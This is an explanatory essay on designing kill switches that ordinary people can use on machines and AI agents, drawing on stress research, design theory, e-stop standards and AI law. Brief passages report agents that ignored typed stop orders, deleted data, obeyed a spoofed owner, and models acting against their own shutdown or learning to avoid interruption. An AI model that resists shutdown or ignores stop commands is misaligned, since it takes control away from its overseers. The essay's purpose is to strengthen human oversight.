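# Kill switches that ordinary users can find, understand and use

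## What a kill switch asks of the person who uses it

A kill switch is any control meant to let a person halt a running machine, program or service. Examples include the red button at the foot of an escalator, the mute button on a smart speaker, the lock a parent sets on a child's tablet and the command that cancels a computer program. The term was often in the news in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for slower development of the most powerful systems and a co-founder of one of the companies raised the idea of mandatory kill switches for AI. That month, Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that Mark Nitzberg, director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, sees the idea as still closer to an aspiration for AI, whereas a factory has one big switch that shuts off every machine.

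That debate is mostly about companies and governments. Ordinary people come across kill switches at home, at work and while commuting, usually without training and often after something has started to go wrong.

### The six steps of a stop

In an invented case, a parent asks a household assistant to keep the kitchen stocked. The assistant is an AI agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a user's goal, and it can use the family's grocery account and a payment card. One evening a receipt arrives for forty cartons of milk, and a few minutes later another arrives for dog food, though the family has no dog. Six things have to happen for the parent to stop the assistant.

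1. She notices. The only sign is a pair of emails, and she may be driving.
2. She decides to stop it. Perhaps her partner wanted the milk for a school event, or perhaps a halt will also cancel tomorrow's real delivery.
3. She finds the control. The assistant has a phone app, a kitchen speaker and a website, and the stop may be in only one of them.
4. She works it correctly. The app may ask for a password that only her partner knows.
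5. The system actually halts. An order may be halfway through checkout at that moment.
6. She confirms that it has halted. A quiet phone could mean that the assistant has stopped, or that it is filling the next basket.

The user has to complete every step within the time budget, the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the harm. Failing at any one step makes the whole attempt fail. If each of the six steps succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed only about 53% of the time. Real steps are not independent (someone who used the button last month will find it faster and work it better), so the figure only illustrates how quickly small chances of failure compound.

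Even stopping the system involves a choice that the user rarely sees. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems and point out that a designer has to decide whether the system aborts at once or finishes the current step, and how it rolls back work safely.

Some people can see a danger but have no way to act on it. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) imagines a connected oven that an AI agent allows to overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. The child may well see the smoke, but stopping the oven requires permissions the child doesn't have, and the oven has no plain button that anyone present could press.

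### What keeps running afterwards

Controls differ in what they halt, and every common kind leaves something going.

An emergency stop is a dedicated physical control that halts a machine with a single human action and overrides its other functions. Stopping an escalator normally leaves it in a safe state, meaning that it does no further harm. Stopping a chemical plant may not, because, as Perez explains, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check. An abrupt halt can stop the machinery while the reaction continues and gets out of control.

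A pause stops work temporarily and lets it resume later without being lost. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the example of a driver who interrupts automatic parking until a group of small children has passed. The parking system stays active in the background, ready to take over again, and some systems would resume by themselves after a preset time. Resuming automatically suits parking, but a parent who pauses the grocery assistant at bedtime and thinks of it as switched off could find in the morning that it has resumed and ordered more milk.

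In a takeover, the user stops the system and does the next steps personally, but the task stays open. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page tells users to take control of the agent's browser when a website asks for a login, and to log in themselves. Once they hand control back, the agent tries to continue from where it was. If the parent takes over only to empty the basket, the standing instruction to keep the kitchen stocked still applies.

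Revocation means withdrawing a device's, program's or person's standing permission to reach accounts, data or equipment. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes a commercial revocation product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that the agent needs. The equivalent at home is removing the payment card, which prevents further purchases, but the grocer still packs the order already placed. More generally, Perez notes that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and that someone has to close each of them in turn.

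A user can also cut the power. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall. That works for a machine in the room, but the user has to unplug the machine that is running the program. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, that browser runs on a remote computer and a task can continue after the user has left. Similarly, if a program in a data centre places the shopping orders, unplugging the kitchen speaker would silence the speaker but not stop the orders.

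### Discoverable, legible and trusted

A control is discoverable if a person who needs it can find it without being shown where it is. A stop in the third layer of a settings menu fails this test, even though a patient user might reach it. Feng and colleagues raise the same concern about the settings for an agent's stored memory, which a developer can discourage people from using by making them hard to find. Making a control easy to find also has a drawback. Perez observes that a conspicuous escalator button leads to false activations, in which someone triggers a stop without need, as well as rescues.

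A control is legible if a person can tell what it will do and what state it is in now. Herrmann gives the example of automatic brakes in trucks. Some drivers switch the brake off near motorway entrances, where cars cutting in trigger it, and occasionally forget to switch it back on. They know what the switch does but have lost track of its current setting. The parent would more likely be unsure of the effect, because she can't tell from the word "Stop" on a screen whether it will end this order, tonight's orders or the whole arrangement.

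To trust a kill switch, a user has to believe that it works and that using it will not cause too much trouble. The second belief is easy to overlook because it has little to do with engineering quality. Herrmann argues that people avoid an emergency stop when it brings a serious interruption and a slow restart, and so let the process run. His chapter supports this with reasoning and worked examples but no observations of users, so it is still a hypothesis. Vermeer says much the same of companies, which have competitive and operational reasons to leave a system on even where a switch would be trivial to build. Both describe non-use, in which a stop is available and needed but nobody uses it.

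Herrmann uses "over-trust" for confidence that exceeds a system's real reliability. A parent who over-trusts the assistant will explain away the dog food and never look for a button. A parent who distrusts the button may see the problem and still hesitate, and a better-designed button helps only in this second case.

### Why a typed "stop" differs from a button

Most appliances only run the programme a person started, but an AI agent can take further actions she didn't choose while she does nothing. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system that takes in information about its surroundings, decides with some independence what to do, and acts on a goal the user has set. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, sets a practical threshold, requiring a system to be able to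 use software tools at least three times on its own, choose which tools to use, and change things on a computer.

An agent works in a loop. Its language model only produces text. When that text contains a request, such as "place this order", a surrounding program carries it out, using the account it has access to, and returns the result to the model, which produces the next request. The loop can repeat without anyone typing anything, so an agent can continue until the task is finished, whereas a chatbot waits after each answer. OpenAI's *Tasks in ChatGPT* describes tasks that a schedule or an event in a connected app can start. The parent may therefore receive the milk on Thursday even though she sent her last message on Sunday.

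She can try to stop the loop in two ways. She can write to the model, which processes her message alongside the original instruction to keep the kitchen stocked. Perez notes that even a firm instruction is only one consideration among others. Or she can use a control that stops the surrounding program. This works whatever the model writes next, because the program is what turns the model's text into action.

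On a phone, a stop command and an ordinary message to the agent can look identical. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people direct through chat apps. Its help page lists phrases that abort a running task, including "stop", "please stop" and "halt", but the user must send the phrase as a standalone message. According to OpenClaw's *Slash commands*, a program called the Gateway handles commands that begin with a slash, and these must also be the only content of the message. By that rule "stop" ends the run, while "stop, we don't need any more milk" is presumably treated as conversation. People in a hurry tend to write the second kind of sentence. The difference matters in practice, since in February 2026 an agent kept deleting a user's inbox after the user had typed orders to stop.

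An agent can also obey a typed stop command from the wrong person. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop button inside the owner's account at least makes it clear who is pressing it.

### Whether a system can be interrupted, and by whom

Researchers use "interruptibility" to describe a property of the machine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as human operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, with mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. It advises developers to build those mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop.

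In AI research, the term dates to Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which concerns reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore averages at most 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner wanted the opposite. In other cases, a program might learn to disable the shutdown button.

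Their remedy is to treat an interruption as something imposed on the robot's behaviour and keep it out of what the robot learns about the task. At each moment the probability of an action is

θ·I × (its probability under the interruption policy) + (1 − θ·I) × (its probability under the robot's own policy).

The interruption policy might be "stand still". The term I indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, and θ caps the probability of interruption. This cap rises toward 1 over time so that the robot can still explore early on. A learner is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, its own policy ends up as good as if no interruption would ever come again. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a standard method, has this property. Sarsa, a closely related method, lacks it because it learns from the actions the robot actually took, including forced ones, but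 a small change to its update rule fixes this.

They add in a remark on the formula that neither θ nor I measures how likely a person is to press the red button, because both describe what happens after someone has pressed it. That limit is sensible for a mathematical result, but it leaves noticing the problem, deciding to act, finding the button and pressing it outside the theory. Technical interruptibility therefore covers only the fifth of the parent's six steps, while all six are needed for practical interruptibility, which means that an ordinary person can stop the system in time and know that she has stopped it.

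The technical side is unfinished too: Perez reviews tests in which some AI models acted against their own shutdown.

OpenAI wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that users can easily interrupt the agent, take over the browser or stop tasks at any point. The software may allow all of this, but whether people find it easy is a separate question. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop in 20 of the 30 products they studied. Four others had none on record even though they run autonomously, and two of the five browser agents gave users no way to step in during a run. The researchers worked from public documents and demonstrations and did not test how the agents behave, so some products may have controls that these sources don't show. Wang and colleagues add that what a person can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how a company deploys an agent, so the same model may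 be easy to halt in one product and nearly impossible to halt in another.

### Where the evidence comes from

Theories of human behaviour under stress predict which steps will fail first. Standards and laws specify what a manufacturer must provide, such as the "stop" button or similar procedure that the European Union requires for high-risk AI. Neither involves observing people as they use a kill switch. Laboratory experiments do, and they are the best way to compare two designs because the experimenter can fix the time available and keep everything else equal. However, participants know that they are in a study and that nobody is likely to let them get hurt. Accident investigations examine events with real stakes, sometimes with footage that shows who walked past the button, but they mostly leave out the stops that worked because they begin with a disaster.

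Surveys and uptake figures can show how many parents have switched on a control, but not how well they use it on a difficult evening. Interviews are better for learning why someone gave up, and device tests can show whether a mute light is accurate. Usage records from AI products cover far more people than any of these methods, but they don't distinguish users who could not find the stop button from those who were content to let the agent run.

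Incident collections contain failures that nobody would stage. Wang and colleagues drew 695 cases from 3,754 records in two public repositories and found that the reports rarely give consistent information on whether an agent needed approval before acting or was running in the background. Readers often cannot tell whether the person had a working stop control within reach. The number of successful stops, which seldom make the news, is also unknown.

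## What theory predicts about stopping a system under stress

Most people who need a kill switch in a hurry are frightened, or at least surprised. Designers commonly assume that this state changes how a person can use a control. Friedman gives the popular version of this assumption in *Designing For Stress And Emergency*, an article for software designers. He writes that in an emergency, peripheral vision narrows, reading comprehension drops and fine motor skills deteriorate. He cites no studies for these claims, and the research supports some of them much better than others.

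### What stress does to a person at the controls

In 1959, the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that emotional arousal narrows attention to the central parts of a scene at the expense of the edges. Davis, Hogan and Hart (2024), in *Myths of trauma memory*, find considerable support for this, but also show that it is hard to predict what a person will treat as central. Witnesses to an armed crime tend to look at the weapon and remember the face poorly. A parent watching money leave her account might likewise stare at the falling balance and miss the stop button next to it. However, in one experiment reported in *Flexible processing of distractor stimuli under stress*, stress did not measurably change how well participants adjusted to distractions.

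*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled 51 studies with 2,486 participants. Stress lowered working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and update it, by 0.20 standard deviations, which puts the average stressed person at about the 42nd percentile of an unstressed group. The loss was 0.30 when the task demanded a lot of working memory and close to zero otherwise. Stress also lowered the ability to switch between rules by 0.30, though only six studies had measured it, and the ability to ignore distractions by 0.21. According to *The effects of stress on working-memory-related prefrontal processing* (Geissler, Frings and Domes, 2025), working memory suffers mainly in the first 10 minutes after the stress and again after 25 minutes. Most urgent stops would fall in those first 10 minutes.

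Stress just before or during recall also makes it harder to remember what one has already learned. Shields, Sazma and colleagues (2017) found this in *The Effects of Acute Stress on Episodic Memory*, a meta-analysis of 113 studies and 6,216 people. It is therefore risky to rely on someone remembering a stop procedure they read once, months ago.

Studies disagree about whether stressed people can hold back an action. Researchers often measure this with the stop-signal task, in which participants respond quickly to a stimulus but must cancel the response when a signal appears. The task tests whether people can stop their own hand, not a machine, so it bears on someone who is about to tap "Approve" out of habit. The 2016 meta-analysis found that stress improved this kind of restraint by 0.30. In a commentary, Dang (2017) argued that the analysis had misclassified its inhibition tasks and that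 its conclusion might be misleading.

However, a large later trial, *Testing three models of cognitive stress effects* (Weckesser, Grosskopf and colleagues, 2026), found that young men were worse at cancelling a response after stress, particularly 40 to 80 minutes later. The 303 men put a hand in ice water and counted backwards from 2043 in steps of 17 while facing a camera. Their visual perception and task switching did not change afterwards, but they were worse at prioritising one of two simultaneous tasks.

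Mikneviciute, Ballhausen and colleagues (2022), in *Does older adults' cognition particularly suffer from stress?*, found that healthy people with an average age of 60 or more showed no loss of working memory under stress, and possibly a slight gain. Designers therefore can't assume that the oldest users will cope worst.

The claim that stress impairs reading has the least support of the popular claims. The closest evidence is about listening. *Acute stress negatively impacts on-task behavior and lecture comprehension* found that stressed students understood less of a lecture, but following a lecture is very different from reading a one-word label.

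The best evidence on fine movement comes from surgery. Tam, Bateman and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of stress on surgical performance*, reviewed 19 studies of surgeons, trainees and medical students, mostly in simulators. Under stress, participants generally made more errors, took longer and moved their instruments less economically. Three studies found no overall decline, but two of them used only music or room temperature as the stressor. Mild stress can also help. *The Effect of Acute Exercise and Psychosocial Stress on Fine Motor Skills* found that it made high school students more precise with their hands. Large movements seem to be less impaired by stress. *The Impact of Acute Stress Physiology on Skilled Motor Performance*, a review written with policing in mind, illustrates the difference with a stock film scene in which the victim runs from an attacker without trouble but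 then can't get the key into the lock.

Nearly all of this research uses moderate stress, because anything worse would be unethical. *Stress-induced HPA activation in virtual navigation and spatial attention performance* cites a few exceptions, including studies of a mock prisoner-of-war camp and parachute training, which consistently show impaired spatial performance. However, soldiers and special forces candidates are unusual people, and nobody knows how closely an ordinary user in an emergency would resemble them. The stress that laboratories can produce reduces performance only modestly on average. A worried user can probably still read the word "Stop", but is less likely to manage a procedure that requires remembering several things at once.

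### Designing for the abilities that survive danger

Human-factors researchers developed the direct perception–action coupling model to describe what an operator can still do when life is at risk, as in firefighting, aviation or combat. According to the model, danger distorts perception, alters movement and leaves people unable to process symbolic information such as words and codes. They can only see what an object's shape, size and position allow them to do with it, without working it out (direct perception), and act physically on what they see with little deliberate planning.

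A fire door with a bar across it relies on both abilities. The bar is at hand height and looks as if it will give way, and a person who runs into it opens the door. A large raised button that can be slapped with the palm works similarly. Stopping an agent from a phone can require nearly every ability that is lost under stress according to the model: entering a code, remembering which app is in charge, reading a menu and hitting a small target. The app may then ask "Cancel this task?" and offer "OK" and "Cancel", so the user has to work out which one keeps the agent running.

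The model is a design proposal supported by examples, and it claims more about symbols than the modest laboratory effects support. It also comes from dangerous occupations. Rosenfeld Media's *Life and Death Design* notes that people turn to ordinary software in a crisis, for instance to order a taxi when a date has become threatening, which is a reason to take the model seriously at home.

Software poses a harder problem for the model, because there may be nothing to perceive. Vicente and Rasmussen observed in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* that operators of complex technical systems cannot see the properties that matter for their goals with the unaided eye. An agent that deletes the wrong folder makes no sound or smell, unlike an overheating oven, which smokes. The agent's designer has to create a sign that a person can see or hear, and even an excellent stop button is useless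 if that sign is poorly chosen.

Practising the stop beforehand may also help. *The effects of challenge and threat states on performance outcomes*, an updated meta-analysis, tests the idea that people perform better when they feel they have the resources to meet a demand than when the demand seems too great. Someone who has already tried the stop when nothing was wrong may well feel more able to use it under stress.

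### Norman's two gulfs

Donald Norman, the cognitive scientist who wrote *The Design of Everyday Things*, described two gaps between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution is the gap between what a person wants and the actions that will bring it about. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the machine has done and what the person can tell about it. Both gulfs are narrow on an escalator because there is one red button and the steps visibly stop.

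The parent with the grocery assistant faces a wide gulf of execution. She wants it to buy nothing more tonight, but the app offers "Pause", "Cancel task" and "Disconnect account". None of these labels matches her goal, so she has to work out what each one would do while another order may be on its way. A control labelled "Buy nothing until I say so" would spare her that work.

After pressing stop, the user has to work out what the system has done, a difficulty known as the gulf of evaluation. The message "Stopping..." could mean that the phone has sent the request, that the agent has received it, or that the agent has acted on it. A more useful message would be "Stopped at 19:42. One order had already gone to the grocer. Nothing else will run until you restart." If the same button stops and restarts the agent, an unclear response is dangerous, because a person who sees no change will press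 again and restart the agent. Emergency stops on machines prevent this by latching, which means that the button stays in until someone resets it.

Herrmann arrives at similar requirements by different reasoning. He wants users to have the information they need to judge whether and how to intervene, without having to remember the system's earlier state. He also wants everyone affected, not only the person who intervened, to understand when an intervention begins and ends. Otherwise, in a household, a parent's partner may restart a system the parent has just stopped. He adds that no empirical study has yet derived such requirements.

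### The time budget as a sum

A stop succeeds only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to reach + time to halt < time to harm.

"Reach" covers both finding the control and working it. The sum has to fit within the time to harm. It leaves out confirmation, which comes after the halt, but if the first attempt fails, the person has to notice the failure and try again in the time left.

Suppose an agent tidying a family's photo archive starts moving wedding pictures into the bin, which it will permanently empty 40 seconds later. One owner is watching the screen. The other is in another room and checks her phone every ten minutes, so her average delay is 300 seconds. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

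| Time in seconds | Watching the screen | In another room with a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 | 300 |
| Decide | 8 | 20 |
| Reach | 3 | 25 |
| Halt | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 350 |
| Against a budget of 40 | 22 to spare | 310 too late |

The owner with the phone takes longer to decide because a notification gives her less information than the screen would. She also takes longer to reach the stop control because she has to unlock the phone, open the app and look for it. With these delays, she would be too late even if she looked at her phone the moment the trouble began, because she would need 50 seconds and have only 40.

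A bigger button shortens only the reach. Fitts's law, a standard result about pointing movements, gives the movement time as

a + b × log₂(distance ÷ width + 1),

where a and b are constants that researchers measure. Doubling the width of a button saves at most b, which is typically a tenth or two of a second for a hand or a mouse. A larger button may also be quicker to spot, and that could save a few seconds on a crowded screen. It does nothing for a person who hasn't noticed the trouble or can't decide what it means, and it doesn't make the agent halt any faster.

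Other changes to the photo example do more:

- A loud alarm cuts the time to notice from 300 seconds to 5. The total falls to 55 seconds, which is still too late.
- A stop on the phone's lock screen cuts the reach from 25 seconds to 8. On its own it leaves a total of 333 seconds, but together with the alarm it brings the total down to 38, just inside the budget.
- A ten-minute delay before the agent empties the bin raises the budget to 640 seconds. The owner then succeeds about 98% of the time without an alarm or a better button, provided that the trouble starts at a random moment between two looks at her phone.

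A person who hasn't noticed a problem isn't stressed yet, so research on stress helps explain how long people take to decide and to reach the switch, but not how long they take to notice the problem. For the owner in the other room, noticing is by far the largest part of the total time.

Some harms happen too fast for any person to stop. One AI agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds, and even the owner at the screen needs twice that long to stop it. Perez argues that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself first and then calls a person. He notes that certified flight-control systems already go further and override the human. Other harms happen in stages, so a late stop can still prevent the next stage.

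### Pressing as a wager

Deciding takes time partly because a needless stop costs something. A person who weighs the consequences should press when

p × H > (1 − p) × C,

where p is the probability that the harm is real, H is the harm that a stop would avoid and C is the cost of stopping for nothing. Rearranging gives the confidence she needs before pressing: p must exceed C ÷ (C + H).

Suppose the owner of the photos would lose $400 worth of pictures if the agent destroyed them. If restarting the agent costs her $20 in time and trouble, she should stop it as soon as she thinks there is a 5% chance that something is wrong. The threshold rises to 20% if restarting costs $100, and to 50% if it costs $400. In the last case, she should let the agent carry on even when she thinks there is a 40% chance that it is destroying the pictures.

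This version assumes that H is what remains after she pays for the restart. If $400 is the full value of the pictures and she must pay for the restart even when the alarm is real, the condition becomes p × H > C. She then needs to be more than 25% confident to justify the $100 restart, and the $400 restart is never worth it.

Doubt about the control, like a costly restart, raises the confidence a user needs before stopping the system. If she believes the stop works only half the time, the harm she can expect to avoid falls to $200, and by the first formula she needs 33% confidence instead of 20% to justify the $100 restart.

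The decision to press a stop button depends on the consequences for the person pressing it. A commuter who stops an escalator risks embarrassment and angry strangers, while the benefit goes to someone else. A commuter who thinks only of himself will therefore hesitate in situations where someone who considered everyone's interests would press the button.

The more certain the user needs to be before pressing, the less time she has left to act. If a 5% chance of a fault justifies pressing, the first odd file is reason enough, but if the threshold is 50%, she will probably wait for several more and use up some of her 40 seconds. A burdensome restart raises the threshold, so it can make her press too late even when the button itself is unchanged.

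People don't do this arithmetic in an emergency, but the formula shows which way their behaviour should shift if they respond to consequences at all.

### The case for a smaller, reversible control

Herrmann's argument for what he calls intervenability fits this model closely. If people let a process run because an emergency stop means an awkward restart, the remedy is an option between shutting the system down and letting it continue. His intervention is temporary, like the pause in automatic parking, but it can also change how the system handles a single case. He compares it to the knob on an office coffee machine that adds water to one cup without changing the settings for the next person.

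In the photo example, a pause that costs the owner $5 would be worth pressing at a confidence of 1.2%, compared with 20% for the stop with the $100 restart. She could act on a faint suspicion and look into it afterwards. However, at exactly 1.2%, she would make about 80 needless pauses for every useful one. That is a fair price if each pause really costs only $5, but the design has to tolerate frequent false activations.

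Hick's law, a classic finding about reaction times, implies that a second control would slow the choice only slightly, which makes delay a weak objection even when seconds count. Under this law, the time to choose grows with log₂(n + 1), where n is the number of equally likely options. With a typical laboratory value of about 0.15 seconds per doubling of n + 1, going from one button to two adds roughly a tenth of a second, and going from one to six adds less than a third of a second.

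But those figures come from practised people responding to simple signals. A parent choosing between "Pause" and "Shut down" has to understand the difference and predict what each will do. The 2016 meta-analysis found that stress impairs this kind of demanding mental work, and the 2026 trial found a similar weakness in setting priorities. She may also pause a machine that she needed to shut down.

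This objection applies more strongly to Herrmann's full scheme than to a single pause button. He sorts interventions into six levels of mental effort, from simply interrupting the system, through taking manual control and changing a threshold, to coordinating several automated processes at once, and he wants the interface to offer whichever levels suit the task. The lowest level requires little more than deciding when to resume, so an emergency control could address the objection by offering only that level until the system has stopped, and the others afterwards.

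A software kill switch could be one large control that pauses every action at the first press, then asks whether to resume, take over or shut down for good. This keeps the choice simple and makes a press easy to undo. The system should stay paused until the user answers. This design works only where pausing is safe. A person whose sleeve is caught in a machine needs an emergency stop that cuts the power, however long the restart takes.

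Herrmann concedes that the idea is hard to test because no complete intervention interface exists yet and the problems it addresses are rare and hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

### Predictions that evidence can check

Even so, the models make claims that observations could contradict.

1. Failed stops should lose most of their time before anyone reaches for the control, especially when the person is elsewhere. Accident records in which people noticed at once and then fumbled with the button would count against this.
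2. A larger or brighter button should help people who are already looking for it and make little difference to anyone else.
3. Non-use should rise with the cost of restarting, even where the control is in plain view. If people ignore cheap stops as often as expensive ones, the wager model is wrong or the costs that matter are social.
4. People should stop machines that smoke, shake or make a noise sooner than software that fails silently, even when the stakes are equal.
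5. Where a control gives no clear response, people should press it repeatedly, pull the plug or wrongly believe that they have succeeded.
6. Adding a pause beside a full stop should lead to earlier interventions when there is time to think, and to more hesitation and wrong choices when there isn't. A pause that brought earlier stops under time pressure too, without more errors, would answer the main objection to intervenability.

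## What standards and laws require of a stop control

If stress leaves people able to make large movements but worse at remembering procedures, an emergency control should be big, obvious and the same everywhere. Machine builders already follow rules of this kind, most of which come from two international standards, ISO 13850 on the principles of the emergency stop function and IEC 60204-1 on the electrical equipment of machines. The rules matter most in workplaces, where an employer can train people and inspect equipment, so they may not all suit members of the public, such as an escalator rider or a parent using a phone.

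### The rules for machines

A single human action must be enough to trigger an emergency stop. In Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* (2024), specialists from the sensor maker Sick list the accepted devices: a palm button, a pull cord, an uncovered foot pedal, a hand-operated rod and a bar that a person can push with the body. A worker whose sleeve is caught in rollers may need the pedal or the bar because only a foot or hip is free.

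The emergency stop also takes priority over all other functions in every operating mode, so the person pressing it doesn't need to know whether the machine is running automatically, under manual control or in a maintenance routine.

The button is red and any surface behind it is yellow. According to Control Design's *E-stop devices can take many forms* (2024), the American standard NFPA 79 reserves this pairing for emergency stops, so someone who has learned it on one machine can find the stop on another. ISO 13850 discourages words and symbols on the button or its background because people would lose time working out what they mean, though it allows some markings where necessary. Some American enclosures carry an emergency-stop label. Leaving out words makes sense for workers who know the colours, but members of the public who don't might do better with the word "Stop".

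An emergency stop button stays pushed in until a person deliberately twists or pulls it out, and this reset must not restart the machine. In Control Design's *What is an emergency stop?* (2023), the safety manager Mark Eitzman explains that restarting takes a separate, intentional command. Suppose a packing line has been stopped because a worker's hand is caught between the rollers. A colleague at the far end finds the button pushed in, assumes that somebody leaned on it and pulls it out. If that restarted the line, the rollers would turn with the worker's hand still between them.

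The Sick specialists explain that an emergency stop must have "direct opening", which means the movement of the button itself forces the electrical contacts apart. A picture of a red button on a touchscreen doesn't qualify, because a screen can only send a request to software, and it stops working if it loses power or someone reprograms it. NFPA 79 explicitly rules out flat switches and graphical representations, although one contributor to the Control Design article thought touchscreen stops were technically feasible. A remote control can serve as an additional trigger if the required device is there too.

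Portable and wireless stops create another danger, that someone presses a button that isn't connected to anything. IEC 60204-1 requires the system to monitor the wireless link, show its status and warn the operator before control is lost. If the signal is lost for longer than a set time, the machine must stop by itself. ISO 13850 also covers unplugged control units, which still look like working emergency stops. Manufacturers can light the button only while it is active, cover it when it is not, or provide a place to store the unit. A fixed stop must also remain available on the machine. A disconnected button can be worse than none, because a person may run out of time to act while trying it.

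New emergency-stop circuits must reach at least Performance Level c, which corresponds to fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours. However reliable the circuit is, someone still has to press the button. The American standard ANSI B11.19 states that an emergency stop "neither detects nor prevents exposure to a hazard". Engineers treat it as a last line of defence behind guards and sensors. The machine rules therefore cover in great detail how people find and operate the control and how the machine stops, but leave detecting the danger mostly to other equipment.

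### Why cutting the power is not always safe

IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three categories of stop:

- **Category 0** removes the power at once. It suits a slow, level conveyor belt, which friction brings to rest almost immediately.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes the power. A machine carrying a tall stack of boxes needs to slow down gradually so that the stack doesn't topple.
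- **Category 2** stops the movement but leaves the power on. A robot arm might hold a part in the air this way while a worker inspects it.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power after it stops could move again. The choice between them depends on the hazard. Cutting the power immediately can stop an unstable load too abruptly. It can also let a heavy spinning load turn for too long. A large centrifuge may coast for minutes without power, while powered braking would stop it much sooner.

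Two-legged robots are harder to stop safely because they stay upright only while their motors keep correcting their balance. A category 0 stop could drop the robot onto the person who pressed the button. In 2025, an ISO working group was drafting a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that balance actively, but it would not cover household robots.

Software has similar hazards. If an agent's program ends after it has paid a bill but before it has recorded the payment, the agent may pay again after a restart. The equivalent of a category 1 stop would finish or undo the current step within a fixed time and then withdraw the agent's access. An ordinary pause is closer to category 2, because the agent stays logged in with all its permissions.

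### The same rules applied to a stop icon

AI agents commonly have a small square icon that appears while the agent is working and ends the current run with one tap, but this design would make a poor emergency stop.

| Rule for machines | A one-tap stop icon in an agent's app |
|---|---|
| One human action | Meets it while the app is open, but not if the owner must first unlock a phone and find the task |
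| Priority over all other functions | Meets it only if the tap halts the program that carries out the model's requests, including scheduled ones |
| Red on yellow everywhere | Fails, because each app has its own shape, colour and position |
| Latch until deliberate reset | Fails if the next message or scheduled task can start the agent again |
| No restart on reset | Fails if the same button stops and resumes |
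| No touchscreen icon | Fails by definition |
| Clear signs of an inactive control | Fails if the icon looks the same when the phone is offline |

Better design could fix most of these failures. An app could keep the agent stopped until its owner confirms a restart, and companies could agree on one symbol for the stop control and one place to put it.

The rule requiring a direct-opening contact can't be applied to a program running in a distant data centre, because the user has no wire to break. But a stop still shouldn't depend on the part that may have failed, which is the reason for the rule. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is revoking its access through a separate service.

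The rule that a wirelessly controlled machine must halt when it loses its signal is harder to apply to agents. An agent that stopped whenever its owner's phone lost reception would be safer but much less useful, since people often use agents to get work done while they are away. A reasonable compromise might be to let the agent keep reading and drafting but hold back payments and deletions until the phone reconnects.

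### Europe's stop button

The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires a stop control for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Perez explains that the provider must supply a system that makes this possible, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, assigns the overseers.

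An overseer might be a recruiter responsible for software that ranks job applicants. A parent's use of an AI assistant to buy groceries is not among the Act's high-risk uses, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Article 14 therefore doesn't give consumers a general right to a stop button.

The requirement also does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it by amending the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU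 safety law already regulates.

SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the amendment takes products under the EU's Machinery Regulation, including many robots, out of the AI Act's direct application. The European Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI under the machinery rules. Those rules already require most machines to have an emergency stop. They make an exception where the device would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time. The rules therefore cover one part of the time budget, the time the machine takes to stop.

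Perez points out that the AI Act neither defines a safe state nor explains how a system should reach one. This leaves a lot undecided, because even a simple machine may need power to stop safely, as the stop categories show. Standards could supply the detail. In 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

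### Government shutdown powers in Korea and the United States

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has provided for an "emergency shutdown" since 2020. Under Article 60, the science minister may publish minimum protective measures, including ways to shut down a service in an emergency, and may recommend that companies adopt them. The head of any central government agency may also request a shutdown "if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

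That request can go to a developer, a service provider or someone who only uses the technology. A Korean user could therefore receive a request to stop a system even though the article doesn't guarantee her a control to stop it. Building the shutdown function is only a recommendation for companies. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government could work in a real emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, requires human oversight of high-impact AI but not a shutdown capability.

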